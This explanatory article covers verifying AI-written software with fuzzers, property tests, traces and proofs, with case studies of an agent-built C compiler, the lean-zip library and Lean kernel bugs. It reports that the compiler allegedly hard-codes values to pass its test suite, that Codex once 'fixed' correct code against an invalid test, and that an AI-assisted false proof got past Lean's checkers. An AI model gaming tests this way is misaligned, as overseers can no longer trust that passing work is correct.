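# Checking AI-written software with generated fuzzers, property tests and execution traces in healthcare, finance, aviation and cars

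## How fuzzers, property tests and traces check code that nobody has read

Fuzzing, property-based testing and execution tracing all check a program by running it. A fuzzer feeds the program large numbers of generated inputs and watches for failures. A property-based test also generates inputs, but it checks a stated rule about the output, such as "decompressing a compressed file returns the original". An execution trace records what the program did during one run, in enough detail to examine or replay it later. All three predate AI coding tools, and programmers have long used them alongside code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it goes into use. They matter more now because AI agents, language models that run commands and edit files on their own, write code faster than people can read it.

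Some developers have stopped trying to read the code that AI writes for them. Unread code is code that people use without anyone having read it line by line. This hardly matters in a script that sorts holiday photos, but it matters a good deal in safety-critical software, whose failure can kill, injure or cause very large losses.

### The argument over reading

The best-known defence of leaving code unread came from Robert C. Martin, whose book *Clean Code* taught many programmers to write for human readers. On 23 July 2026 he posted on X that his strategy was to "not read any of the code written by my agents", since only then could he benefit from their productivity. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) quotes the post at length. Instead of reading the code, Martin placed the agents under what he described as extreme constraints, including unit tests, acceptance tests in plain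 language, quality metrics, coverage and mutation testing.

Three weeks earlier Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, had posted the opposite view, "I read the code". *开发者是否应阅读AI生成代码？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, covers the dispute. In it, Cindy Sridharan, a distributed-systems engineer, argues that people who say that Claude wrote all their code and that they do not know how it works cannot debug it. She adds that nobody who cares about reliability should trust them as a supplier. The article also reports that Martin still reviewed the key acceptance procedures himself, so even he had not stopped reading entirely.

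By mid-September Martin had changed his mind about the constraints. *Fragments: September 16* (Fowler, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that the agents had improved so much while he was building his harness that the need for it "was obviated". Martin uses "harness" to mean all the constraints around an agent, whereas in testing the word usually means only the small piece of code that connects a fuzzer or a test to the program under test. Seemann describes the post as walking back, but in it Martin backs away from the constraints and does not promise to start reading code again.

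One experiment gives limited support to Martin's claim that strong agents no longer need such constraints. In *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?*, Jain (2026) had coding agents build the same web service with and without a set of machine-readable specifications and checks. *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), a summary on an AI-run blog, reports the results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol succeeded in all ten runs either way, and the constraints multiplied its token use by about 10.5. A cheaper model went from three successes in ten without the constraints to ten in ten with them. The experiment covered only one well-specified service. Although the strong agent didn't need supervision while it worked, Jain still needed 178 acceptance tests, which the agents' own checks had never included, to know that the unconstrained runs had succeeded.

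Seemann, a programmer and author, worries instead about liability. He first responded to Martin by asking how anyone who does not read the code can know that it is correct, but then conceded that reading it does not guarantee correctness either. Off-by-one errors and similar mistakes survive careful inspection, even if some research rates code review among the more effective ways of catching bugs. He sees no inherent barrier to a release process that language models run from end to end, and thinks it only has to do better than the human one. But even a lower defect rate is not zero, and the defects that get through may resemble those of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients deadly overdoses. Seemann points out that a court cannot send a language model to prison, but can sentence whoever signed off on the release.

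Other developers fall between the two camps. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, withdrew his earlier advice to review every generated line, but insists that every change still needs some review and a person who owns the decision to ship it. Bouchery (2026), in *I No Longer Read My Agents' Code*, relies on a specification. His agent derives tests from it before writing any code, then compiles the tests into a script that runs without a language model, so no model can hallucinate a pass. He adds that the verdict "is only as good as the test". Fowler, in *Fragments: October 4* (2026), reports a more radical view from the developer Geoffrey Huntley, who no longer thinks human readability is the goal. Fowler noticed that in Huntley's own example, a model translates a function into Python to explain it, which suggests that people will still want some kind of code to look at.

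It is hard to say how common the practice is, because the surveys ask about related practices and their sponsors mostly sell products meant to fix the problem. *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, 2026) reported in November on a study which found that verification "has not kept pace". In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publication for software managers, 47% said that their organisations rely on agents to review the code those same agents wrote. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) adds that only 26% were very confident of understanding AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones, and that CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, paid for the survey. ITPro reported that Sonar, another code-review company, found that 96% of developers do not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly and that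 fewer than half review it before committing it. ITPro also reported a survey by the testing company Tricentis, which found that 60% of organisations ship untested code and 32% admit to doing so knowingly.

The Tricentis figure is more worrying. Code that nobody has read may still have passed millions of tests, but if nobody has tested it either, its users are the first to find out what it does.

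### One wrong dose

An invented example is enough to show how the three methods differ. An infusion pump must deliver 50 mg of a drug from a solution of 5 mg/mL over 4 hours. That is 10 mL in 4 hours, so the right rate is 2.5 mL/h. Suppose an agent writes this routine in Python, and nobody reads it:

```
1  def infusion_rate(dose_mg, mg_per_ml, hours):
2      volume_ml = dose_mg / mg_per_ml
3      rate = volume_ml // hours
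4      return rate
```

In Python, `/` is ordinary division and `//` is integer division, which drops any fraction, so line 3 turns 2.5 into 2. The pump runs at 2 mL/h for 4 hours and delivers 8 mL, which contains 40 mg. The dose is a fifth too low, and the program raises no error.

To fuzz this routine, a tester first writes a harness. The fuzzer produces raw bytes, so the harness might take three of them, treat each as a whole number from 0 to 255, and pass them to the routine as dose, concentration and hours. Fuzzing also requires an oracle, which is a way to decide whether the program behaved correctly on an input. The usual oracle checks only that the program doesn't crash or hang. The fuzzer soon tries hours = 0, and the program crashes because line 3 divides by zero. A concentration of zero crashes line 2 in the same way. When the fuzzer tries 50, 5 and 4, the routine returns 2.0,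 and the fuzzer goes on to the next input because the program didn't crash or hang.

In the Cambridge lecture *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools*, Khachaturov (2026) sums up fuzzing as "throwing random garbage at the parser until it crashes". A parser is the part of a program that reads a file or message and works out its structure. Khachaturov advises never deploying an AI-written parser without fuzzing it. Barton Miller of the University of Wisconsin named the method in 1988. Two years later, he and his students reported that random characters had crashed or hung between a quarter and a third of the standard Unix utilities they tried.

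The missing 10 mg calls for an oracle that knows something about doses. Here the arithmetic supplies one: rate × hours × concentration must equal the dose. That statement is a property, meaning that it must hold for every valid input. In Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based testing, the test looks like this:

```
@given(integers(1, 500), integers(1, 50), integers(1, 72))
def test_dose(dose, conc, hours):
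    rate = infusion_rate(dose, conc, hours)
    assert abs(rate * hours * conc - dose) <= 0.01 * dose
```

The line that begins with "@given" is the generator, the part of the test that produces valid inputs. The last line is the oracle. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, put the general form in one formula. For a program f with inputs x drawn from a set X, the claim under test is

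∀x ∈ X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

This means that whenever x meets the program's precondition (here, that all three numbers are at least 1), the property P holds between the input and the output. X is usually too large to try in full, so the test samples it.

For 50 mg at 5 mg/mL over 4 hours, the oracle compares 40 mg with 50 mg and the test fails. The first failure Hypothesis finds will probably have less round numbers, such as 437 mg at 13 mg/mL over 31 hours. The library then automatically shrinks the input, trying smaller values for as long as the test still fails. It will likely end at 1 mg at 1 mg/mL over 2 hours, for which the routine returns a rate of zero and the pump never starts. A developer who has never seen the code can guess from this what kind of mistake to look for. Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced this style of testing in 2000 with QuickCheck, a library for the programming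 language Haskell.

The oracle allows a 1% margin because computers store most fractions inexactly. For an order of 1 mg at 1 mg/mL over 49 hours, a correct routine yields a dose of 0.9999999999999999 mg, which an oracle requiring exact equality would report as a failure. Testers call a reported failure that is not a bug a false alarm. It usually occurs because the input was invalid or because the program was never required to satisfy the property. The fuzzer's crash at hours = 0 may also be a false alarm, if the pump's screen never accepts a zero. The margin also lets small errors through. When the right rate is 100.5 mL/h and the routine returns 100, the dose is about half a per cent too low and the test passes.

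An oracle can also be correct but too weak to catch the fault. Every correct infusion routine satisfies "the rate is never negative", but the faulty one also satisfies it every time. Similarly, Naziri and colleagues note that a test that checks only whether a sorting function's output is in order will pass a function that silently drops elements.

When no formula for the right answer is available, differential testing can run two implementations on the same input and treat any disagreement as a possible bug. For a 50 mg dose, a second routine that used exact fractions would return 2.5 mL/h where this one returns 2. If both routines used integer division, they would agree on 2 and the test would miss the fault, which is a real danger when the same model writes both. A metamorphic test instead compares two runs of one program whose inputs differ in a known way. Doubling the dose should double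 the rate, but here 50 mg gives 2 mL/h and 100 mg gives 5.

Somebody still has to read the property that a test checks. Reading one line of arithmetic instead of the whole program saves little work if the program is four lines long, but a lot if it is a compiler. The test is useful only if the property is the right one, and the risk of a wrong property is greatest in teams that let AI write both the code and the tests.

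### What a trace adds

The property test shows that the dose is wrong, but the place where it went wrong is still unknown. A trace of the same run supplies it:

```
line 2   dose_mg = 50, mg_per_ml = 5    volume_ml = 10.0
line 3   volume_ml = 10.0, hours = 4    rate = 2.0
line 4   return 2.0
```

The trace shows that ten divided by four became two on line 3. This partly answers Sridharan's objection, because somebody who has never read a program can follow its trace to the step that failed and read only that step. Her objection still applies to large systems, where the step may lie many thousands of entries back and understanding it may take more context than the trace contains.

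The record above accurately shows what the computer did, but nothing in it looks wrong unless the reader knows that the expected rate was 2.5. A trace therefore needs an outside oracle to judge it, which can be a person, a property, or a specification that another program compares with the record. Unlike the other two methods, tracing can cover real use. Generated inputs are guesses about what the software will encounter, whereas a log from the pump describes the infusion that a patient actually received.

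Failures are harder to replay in systems of many computers, where they may depend on which of two messages arrived first. Deterministic simulation testing runs the whole system inside a simulator that controls time, network and disk, so developers can replay any failure exactly.

### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

Miller's fuzzer sent random characters and hoped. Most fuzzers today steer by coverage, which is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests have run. They work in a loop:

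1. A compiler adds a small counter to every branch of the program, so that each run leaves a record of the branches it took. Many testers also add sanitizers, extra checks that turn silent memory errors into crashes.
2. The tester supplies a few starting inputs, such as some valid files.
3. The fuzzer picks one of its stored inputs and alters it. It flips bits, deletes or repeats a stretch, swaps in awkward numbers like 0 and the largest integer, or splices two inputs together.
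4. The harness runs the program on the result.
5. If the program crashes or hangs, the fuzzer saves the input for a developer.
6. If the run reached a branch that no earlier run had reached, the fuzzer adds the input to its store. Otherwise it throws the input away.
7. The loop returns to step 3, often thousands of times a second.

The sixth step accounts for most of the fuzzer's effectiveness. Suppose a program accepts only files that begin with the four letters DOSE, and compares them one letter at a time. Random bytes pass that check about once in 4.3 billion tries. With coverage feedback, an input that starts with D takes a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps it and varies it until it finds one that starts with DO, and so on through the remaining letters. It usually passes the whole check within a few thousand tries.

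Coverage barely helps a fuzzer test the infusion routine. The routine has no branches, so every input that does not crash runs the same lines, and the fuzzer has no reason to prefer one input over another. Coverage leads a fuzzer to code it has not yet run, but the code that loses the half runs every time. Putting the property into the harness solves this by making a wrong dose count as a crash. There is then little difference between a fuzzer and a property-based test.

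### Testing the tests

High coverage does not guarantee good testing. For example, one test of the infusion routine checks that 50 mg at 5 mg/mL over 5 hours gives 2 mL/h. It runs every line, so coverage is 100%, but it passes despite the fault because the volume, 10 mL, divides evenly by 5.

Mutation testing exposes weak tests of this kind. A tool plants small faults in a program, one at a time, and reruns the tests on each altered copy, or mutant. If any test fails, the mutant is "killed". If they all pass, it survives, which shows the developer a fault that the tests would miss. For example, if a correct routine uses ordinary division on line 3, a natural mutant would use integer division there instead. That mutant passes the five-hour test but fails a four-hour test.

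The share of mutants killed is a better measure than coverage because it depends on the oracle as well as the inputs. Measuring it is slow because the tests must run again for each mutant. Some mutants survive because they don't change what the routine does. If the routine rejected `hours <= 0` and the tool changed this to `hours < 1`, no test with whole hours could tell the two apart. The planted faults are also small slips by design, so a routine whose author misunderstood what the nurse wanted will score as well as any other.

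### What a run of passes is worth

Under Seemann's standard, machine-written software only has to be better than human-written software. Applying this standard requires a failure rate to compare, and tests can put a bound on that rate.

Suppose the program fails on a fraction p of the inputs that the generator draws. A single test passes with probability 1 − p, and N independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. Now look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have been a one-in-twenty fluke:

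(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/N

If N independent tests all pass, the failure rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Strictly, this means that if the failure rate were any higher, all N tests would pass less than 5% of the time.

Hypothesis draws 100 inputs by default, so a pass puts the upper bound on the error rate at 3%. A routine that got 3% of doses wrong would still pass about one run in twenty. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million passing tests, which run quickly for a function this small. Such testing cannot practically show that flight software meets its certification targets, which go down to about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

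The bound depends on conditions that testers can easily break. The tests must be independent, but a coverage-guided fuzzer's tests are not, because it builds each input from earlier ones. The bound also covers only failures that the oracle can detect. For example, the infusion routine never crashes on inputs of 1 and above, so a million fuzzing runs in that range would put its crash rate below three in a million, even though most of the doses are wrong.

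The remaining condition, which matters most for the cases that follow, is that the bound holds only for inputs drawn as the generator draws them. Khachaturov makes the same reservation when he rates the reliability of testing as high, with a footnote reading "for tested paths", and he ranks type systems and mathematical proof above it. Suppose that, to know every right answer in advance, the dose test's generator picks a whole-number rate first, then the hours and the concentration, and multiplies the three to get the dose. Every input is valid and every expected answer is correct. Every test also passes, because the division on line 3 never leaves a fraction to drop. After 10,000 tests the bound is 0.03%. Then a ward orders 50 mg at 5 mg/mL over whole numbers of hours from one to eight, and the routine gets five of the eight rates wrong. Ten million tests from the same generator would lower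 the bound a thousandfold, but the routine would still get those five rates wrong.

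## Fuzzing two programs written by AI agents: a C compiler and a zip library

A C compiler translates C programs into instructions that a processor can run, so a fault in the compiler can introduce errors into any program it compiles, however carefully that program was written. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a C compiler that AI agents had written almost entirely on their own. Other people then tested it with fuzzers that human programmers had written years earlier. Carlini ran the project to find out what the model Claude Opus 4.6 could do, and no lives or money depended on the compiler.

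### Sixteen agents and their tests

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents worked on the same code for two weeks. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. Without internet access, the agents produced about 100,000 lines of code in the programming language Rust. The resulting compiler, CCC (Claude's C Compiler), can build a working Linux kernel for three families of processor. It also compiles large programs such as the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. It is incomplete, since it calls GCC, a long-established C compiler, for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, and its own assembler and linker were still buggy.

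Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. Each agent ran unsupervised in an endless loop that started a new session whenever the last one ended, so it could judge its progress only by the tests. He warns that the tests have to be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug while compiling the Linux kernel, he used GCC as an oracle. A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with CCC. If the kernel then failed, the problem was in the files CCC had compiled, and recompiling some of those with GCC narrowed the search.

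Agents that work towards a fixed set of tests may produce a program that does little beyond passing them. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, called CCC a competent textbook implementation in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), but saw several design choices that seemed to aim at passing tests. Leonardo de Moura, who created the programming language Lean, was harsher in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), writing that CCC hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite and "will not generalize". A fuzzer can check that prediction by generating programs that the agents never saw.

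### How Csmith and YARPGen test a compiler

Random bytes are little use for testing a C compiler, since they almost never form a valid program and the compiler should reject invalid ones. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) presented Csmith, which builds valid programs from a grammar of C. Csmith starts with a single function. At each point it picks a legal kind of statement or expression at random, then chooses variables and types to fill it, creating new ones as needed. After each addition it runs safety checks and discards the new fragment if they fail.

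The checks are necessary because C leaves the result of some operations undefined. If a program adds two signed integers whose sum is too large to store, or reads past the end of an array, the compiler may do anything. The 1999 C standard contains 191 kinds of undefined behaviour. A program with undefined behaviour can give different results under two correct compilers, so the difference would be a false alarm. Csmith avoids some kinds by how it builds programs, and it wraps risky arithmetic in small functions that check the numbers first.

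Every program that Csmith generates ends by printing a checksum, a number computed from the final values of the program's variables. Csmith cannot predict the checksum, so the tester compiles the program with several compilers, or with one compiler at several optimisation settings, and compares the results. If the checksums differ, at least one compiler has miscompiled the program, silently producing incorrect machine code. With three or more compilers, a majority vote usually shows which compiler is wrong.

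This is differential testing. It relies on compilers rarely sharing bugs, and Yang and colleagues had never seen two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a Csmith program. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tried miscompiled at least one valid program.

YARPGen, described in *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020), avoids undefined behaviour without Csmith's protective wrappers, which can hide patterns that a compiler tries to optimise. The programs it generates have no loops, so it can calculate the value of every variable while generating the code. When an operation would be undefined, YARPGen replaces it with a similar one that is safe. For example, negating the most negative 64-bit integer overflows because the positive counterpart does not fit, so YARPGen replaces −x with +x.

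YARPGen tracks every value, so it could also compute the correct checksum in advance, without needing a second compiler. Livinskii and colleagues preferred differential testing because shrinking a failing program changes its correct checksum, so a stored one would have to be updated.

### Eleven fixes and two clean nights

John Regehr's research group at the University of Utah produced both Csmith and YARPGen. Regehr (2026) became curious about CCC when he saw the first fuzzing results in a public bug report. CCC had miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. With a sample this small, the true rate for Csmith programs could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 22%. Even 8% is poor for a compiler that passes 99% of most test suites. When Yang and colleagues ran a million Csmith programs through ten releases of LLVM, the worst release miscompiled 7.5% of them and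 the best 0.0002%.

Regehr connected YARPGen to CCC and waited for a miscompiled program. C-Vise, a shrinking tool, then cut the program to a few lines that still triggered the fault. He gave those lines to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which had GCC and LLVM to compare against, and asked it to fix CCC and add a test for the bug. Then he started YARPGen again. He is not a Rust programmer, and he gave Codex no other guidance. After 11 fixes, YARPGen ran overnight on about 200,000 programs without finding a miscompilation. He switched to Csmith, which also ran about 200,000 programs overnight and found nothing.

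The clean night with Csmith is better evidence than the one with YARPGen, because all 11 repairs responded to YARPGen programs but also removed whatever had made CCC fail on about one Csmith program in seven. If Codex had clumsily patched each failing example separately, as Regehr had half expected, Csmith would almost certainly have kept finding faults. Regehr also points out that CCC could easily have been so specialised to its original tests that no reasonable number of repairs would have helped. The fact that 11 repairs were enough is evidence against de Moura's prediction, at least for the part of C that the two tools cover.

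The loop went wrong once, when C-Vise shrank a program badly and left undefined behaviour in it. The program therefore had no correct output for CCC to match, but Codex started "fixing" the compiler anyway. Regehr noticed and discarded the work. Without supervision, a false alarm like this could lead an agent to change code that was already correct.

### One wrong division

One of the shrunken programs divides 3,357,492,005 by 3 and prints the result. The line `b = a / (long)3` does the division, where `a` is an unsigned 32-bit integer, which can hold whole numbers from 0 to 4,294,967,295. Integer division in C drops the fraction, so the right answer is 1,119,164,001.

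Division is slow on most processors, so compilers usually replace division by a fixed number with a multiplication. To divide a positive signed 32-bit integer x by 3, the textbook method multiplies it by 1,431,655,766 and discards the lowest 32 bits of the product, which amounts to dividing by 2³² and rounding down. The multiplier is (2³² + 2)/3, so before rounding the result is

x/3 + 2x/(3 × 2³²)

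The second term is an error. A signed 32-bit integer cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1, so the error stays below 1/3. The fractional part of x/3 is at most 2/3, so their sum stays below 1 and rounding down gives the right answer. But for 3,357,492,005, the fractional part is 2/3 and the error is about 0.52, so the sum exceeds 1 and the method returns 1,119,164,002.

Codex's summary of one of its fixes is consistent with this program. CCC had marked many unsigned 32-bit values as safe for the signed shortcut, although the larger ones do not fit in a signed 32-bit integer. If CCC used the textbook multiplier, it went wrong only for numbers above 2,147,483,647 that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. These are a sixth of the type's values, but a person writing tests by hand would rarely pick one.

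According to Codex's summaries, ten of the 11 bugs involved a mistake about the width or sign of an integer. Regehr compares them to the errors someone would make writing a C compiler without reading the standard closely, and he doesn't think his group ever found one like them in GCC. Seven arose in optimisations, the steps meant to make the compiled program faster or smaller. CCC gained little from these steps, since Carlini reports that its output with every optimisation on is less efficient than GCC's with every optimisation off.

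### Faults that the clean runs could not show

With 200,000 clean tests from each tool, the 3/N bound puts the miscompilation rate for that tool's programs below 1.5 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. The bound suits Csmith and YARPGen better than a coverage-guided fuzzer because they generate each program independently. About 10% of Csmith's programs apparently never finish and the tester has to cut them off, which leaves about 180,000 useful tests and raises Csmith's bound to 1.7 in 100,000.

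The bound covers only the kinds of program that each tool writes. When Yang and colleagues described Csmith, it generated no strings, floating-point numbers, recursion, function pointers or dynamic memory allocation, all of which are common in real C programs. Regehr used version 1 of YARPGen, which Intel's *yarpgen* page describes as a test of scalar optimisations, which work on single values. A newer version targets loops. Livinskii and colleagues warn that every generator's biases eventually stop it finding bugs in a given compiler, even though many remain. Csmith had reached that point with GCC and LLVM, but YARPGen still found 145 new bugs in them.

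Both tools also generate only valid programs, so they cannot show whether a compiler rejects invalid ones. Derek Jones, who has written several industrial compilers, found in *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) that CCC often accepts them. It allowed arithmetic on whole data structures and clashing declarations of the same name, both of which the C standard requires a compiler to report. He attributes this to the model having learned from published source code, which compiles and so contains no such errors.

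Jones also found code in CCC for an optimisation that avoids calculating the same expression twice, but he saw no sign of it in the machine code from the few tests he tried. Differential testing would never reveal this, because the compiled program still prints the right number. He found both faults with a few hours of reading and some hand-picked examples.

Regehr thinks many programmers could not write a compiler this capable in six months, and he was impressed by Codex's repairs. But CCC barely optimises, it contained basic errors, and it undoubtedly has more of them in parts of C that his tools do not reach. He writes that for people who work on production compilers, it "isn't even a useful prototype". He answers "I don't know!" to the question of whether the repairs are good in any sense beyond seeming to work, and says he does not care to try to understand such a compiler. The 11 fixes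 are therefore unread, and his confidence in them comes from two nights of fuzzing that found no more bugs.

### A zip library with a proof

The two clean nights covered about 400,000 of a practically endless number of possible programs. A mathematical proof can cover every input at once, and in the same month AI agents produced one for lean-zip, a library that packs and unpacks files in common compressed formats, including ZIP and gzip. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops the Lean programming language, had Claude write the library in Lean. Lean is also a proof assistant, a tool that checks mathematical proofs step by step, so the program and its proofs can share the same files. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reports about 660 Claude sessions and 653 merged changes on the project between 19 February and 22 April.

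Claude began with a readable Lean version of zlib, a C library that countless programs use for compression. According to de Moura, this version passed zlib's existing test suite, and Claude then stated its main properties as theorems and proved them with minimal human guidance. The central theorem is that, for any data smaller than one gibibyte and at every compression level, decompressing the compressed data returns the original:

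∀ data, level: size(data) < 2³⁰ ⇒ decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

A property-based test could check the same statement on a sample, but the proof establishes it for all data within the limit. Claude needed the limit only to complete the proof. In slides from June, Lean (2026) shows a version that replaces the limit with a maximum size the caller chooses.

This theorem alone doesn't show that lean-zip compresses anything, because a pair of functions that returned every file unchanged would also satisfy it. The zlib tests and further proofs about the compression format help with this problem. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, but much of a zip program's work is opening files that other people made, some of them hostile. A fuzzer is the obvious way to check how lean-zip handles hostile files.

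### A hundred million attempts to break it

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, software verification researcher Kiran Gopinathan describes having Claude look for bugs in lean-zip. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not see that the code came with proofs and give up early. He also removed the links to the original C library, leaving only Lean code. As with CCC, nothing beyond the experiment depended on the result, but this time an AI agent also prepared the tests.

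Claude built copies of the program with sanitizers and wrote 48 attack files based on past vulnerabilities in zlib. It ran 16 parallel instances of AFL++, a coverage-guided fuzzer, on six parts of the library. In about 19 hours, they ran the program 105,823,818 times and found four crashing inputs, but no memory fault in lean-zip's own code.

Both bugs behind the crashes began with one unchecked number. A ZIP file records how many bytes of compressed data it contains, and lean-zip's archive parser passed that number to Lean's file-reading function without comparing it with the actual size of the file. Claude's fuzzers produced a 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes. The program tried to allocate more memory than the computer had and crashed. This is a denial of service, since anyone who can send the program a file can stop it. The standard unzip program checks the number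 first and handles such a file without trouble.

A file that claims to hold 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, does something worse. It reaches a bug in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, because it needs 24 for its own records. But 64-bit arithmetic starts again from zero after the largest number, and so

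(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 ≡ 23 (mod 2⁶⁴)

The runtime reserves about 23 bytes and then reads as much of the file as it can into them. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory. This is a heap buffer overflow, a kind of bug that attackers have long used to take control of programs. It affected every version of Lean at the time. Lean (2026) fixed it in release 4.29.1 on 14 April, and the same request now produces an out-of-memory error.

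Neither bug contradicts the theorem. The theorem concerns two functions that turn one string of bytes into another. Neither function opens a ZIP archive, and the archive parser had no theorems. The proof also doesn't cover the runtime. Lean's logic treats an array of bytes as an ideal mathematical object, and every Lean proof depends on the underlying C++ code behaving like that object.

Gopinathan finds it remarkable that lean-zip's own code had no memory faults. The theorem probably explains little of this, because it covers the contents of the output, not memory. The archive parser had no faults of its own either, although nobody had proved anything about it. Claude, which had not seen the proofs, attributed the code's safety to Lean's type system, the rules that the language enforces on every program. The fuzzers would have missed a file that unpacked to the wrong contents without a crash.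 For data that lean-zip compressed, only the proof rules out that fault.

### Proof or testing

De Moura considers testing useful but argues that proof should become the stronger option as AI makes proofs easier to produce. He writes that testing gives confidence that is hard to quantify, while a proof covers every possible input. Tests miss bugs caused by a wrong assumption if they are based on the same assumption as the code. He also writes that "a proof cannot be gamed", whereas a sufficiently adversarial program can adapt to any fixed set of tests.

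One of his examples is an encryption library whose running time varies slightly with the secret key. It returns the right answer every time and passes its tests, yet an attacker can learn about the key by timing it. An attempt to prove that the running time never depends on the key would fail and so expose the fault.

The main objection to proving code correct used to be the effort involved. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) says the engineers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof of correctness, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and coding. Its author wrote a decompressor in Lean for Zstandard, a newer compression format. Several language models could prove detailed theorems about its decoding tables in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. The decompressor runs ten times slower than the standard one, so speed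 is still a reason to prefer unproved code.

lean-zip supports de Moura's point about cost. It also exposes a weakness in relying on proof alone, which is that somebody has to decide what to prove. Nobody stated a theorem about the sizes in ZIP headers, so no proof could fail there. The fuzzer found the fault without anyone having thought of it, because "the program must not crash" is a reasonable demand to make of almost any software.

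Csmith had exposed the same kind of boundary fifteen years earlier in CompCert, a C compiler whose optimising stages come with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Yang and colleagues found six bugs in its front end, which had no proof at the time. In one, CompCert gave the wrong result for `-1 <= (1 && x)` because it didn't treat the comparison as signed, a mistake much like those in CCC. Two more came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. They found no bugs in the middle stages after about six years of processor time, although every other compiler they tested had bugs there. CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proof to the integer conversions that had gone wrong.

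CompCert's unproved front end is comparable to lean-zip's unproved archive parser, and its incomplete description of the processor is comparable to the unproved runtime that Lean relies on. But CompCert is better evidence for the value of proof, because Csmith tested for wrong answers, while the fuzzers run on lean-zip tested only for crashes and memory errors.

Since then, people using AI tools have found faults in Lean itself. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function that extracts part of a text. In Lean's logic, the function returns an empty text when given an extremely large position, but the compiled version returned the whole text. A proof that relied on running the compiled code could use this contradiction to prove anything. Lean lists that reliance among a proof's assumptions, so a careful user could have spotted it.

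A bug in July 2026 was more serious because it affected the kernel, the small program that checks every Lean proof. With AI assistance, Ramana Kumar produced a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it without listing any extra assumptions. An independently written checker, nanoda, also accepted the false proof. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, warned that anyone who used Lean proofs as evidence for certification, including certification of flight software, would have to recheck them.

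In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes De Moura's later explanation of how both had failed. The false proof exploited one bug in the kernel and an unrelated one in an older version of nanoda. Checking a proof with two kernels is a kind of differential testing. Here both programs gave the same wrong answer, which Yang and colleagues had never seen two unrelated compilers do. The nanoda bug was public before Kumar's proof appeared, and he could not rule out that the model had seen the report.

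An ordinary proof such as lean-zip's is unlikely to trigger the kernel bug by accident, because exploiting it meant bypassing the part of Lean that normally checks a user's input. But an adversarial author could bypass that check on purpose, and de Moura recommends proof partly as a defence against such authors. Lean's developers have since fixed more kernel bugs, including one that OpenAI's internal models helped find, according to Lean's release notes.

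## Fuzzers written by AI: Google's OSS-Fuzz and two GPU compilers

Until recently, a programmer had to spend hours or days writing harnesses before fuzzing a library like lean-zip. Language models can now do this work. Google has used them to write harnesses for hundreds of open-source projects since 2023, and in May 2026 the compiler engineer Justin Lebar had AI agents write whole fuzzers for two compilers that translate programs for graphics processors (GPUs). In both cases, the AI-written tests checked mostly older code written by people. A great deal of money depends on that code, which includes OpenSSL, used to encrypt connections to banks and shops, and the compilers behind much of the AI industry's computing.

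### Why harnesses held fuzzing back

A fuzzer needs little attention once it is running, but *Orion* (Bazalii and Fleischer, 2025) describes the manual work required before and after the run. An analyst picks the functions worth attacking, reads the code to learn how to call them, and writes a harness that prepares each call and cleans up after it. The analyst often adds some example inputs. After the run, somebody has to work out what caused each crash.

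Google has run OSS-Fuzz, the largest fuzzing service, free of charge for open-source projects since 2016. By May 2025 it had helped to find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs. But developers must write their own harnesses to use it, as *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026) explains, and this has limited the service. Google offers up to $15,000 for harnesses that cover half of a project's code, but still gets few contributions because writing them takes expertise.

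### How a model writes a harness

OSS-Fuzz-Gen is Google's system for writing harnesses with language models. Amusuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseCrashReducer*, published the first full description of it. It works in a loop:

1. The system chooses a function that the project's existing harnesses seldom or never run.
2. An agent reads the function, searches the project for code that calls it, and drafts a harness.
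3. The system compiles the harness. If that fails, the error messages go back to the agent, which repairs the draft.
4. A fuzzer runs the harness for a short time, five minutes in the published experiments.
5. If the program crashes, a second agent examines it with a debugger and decides whether the program or the harness is at fault.
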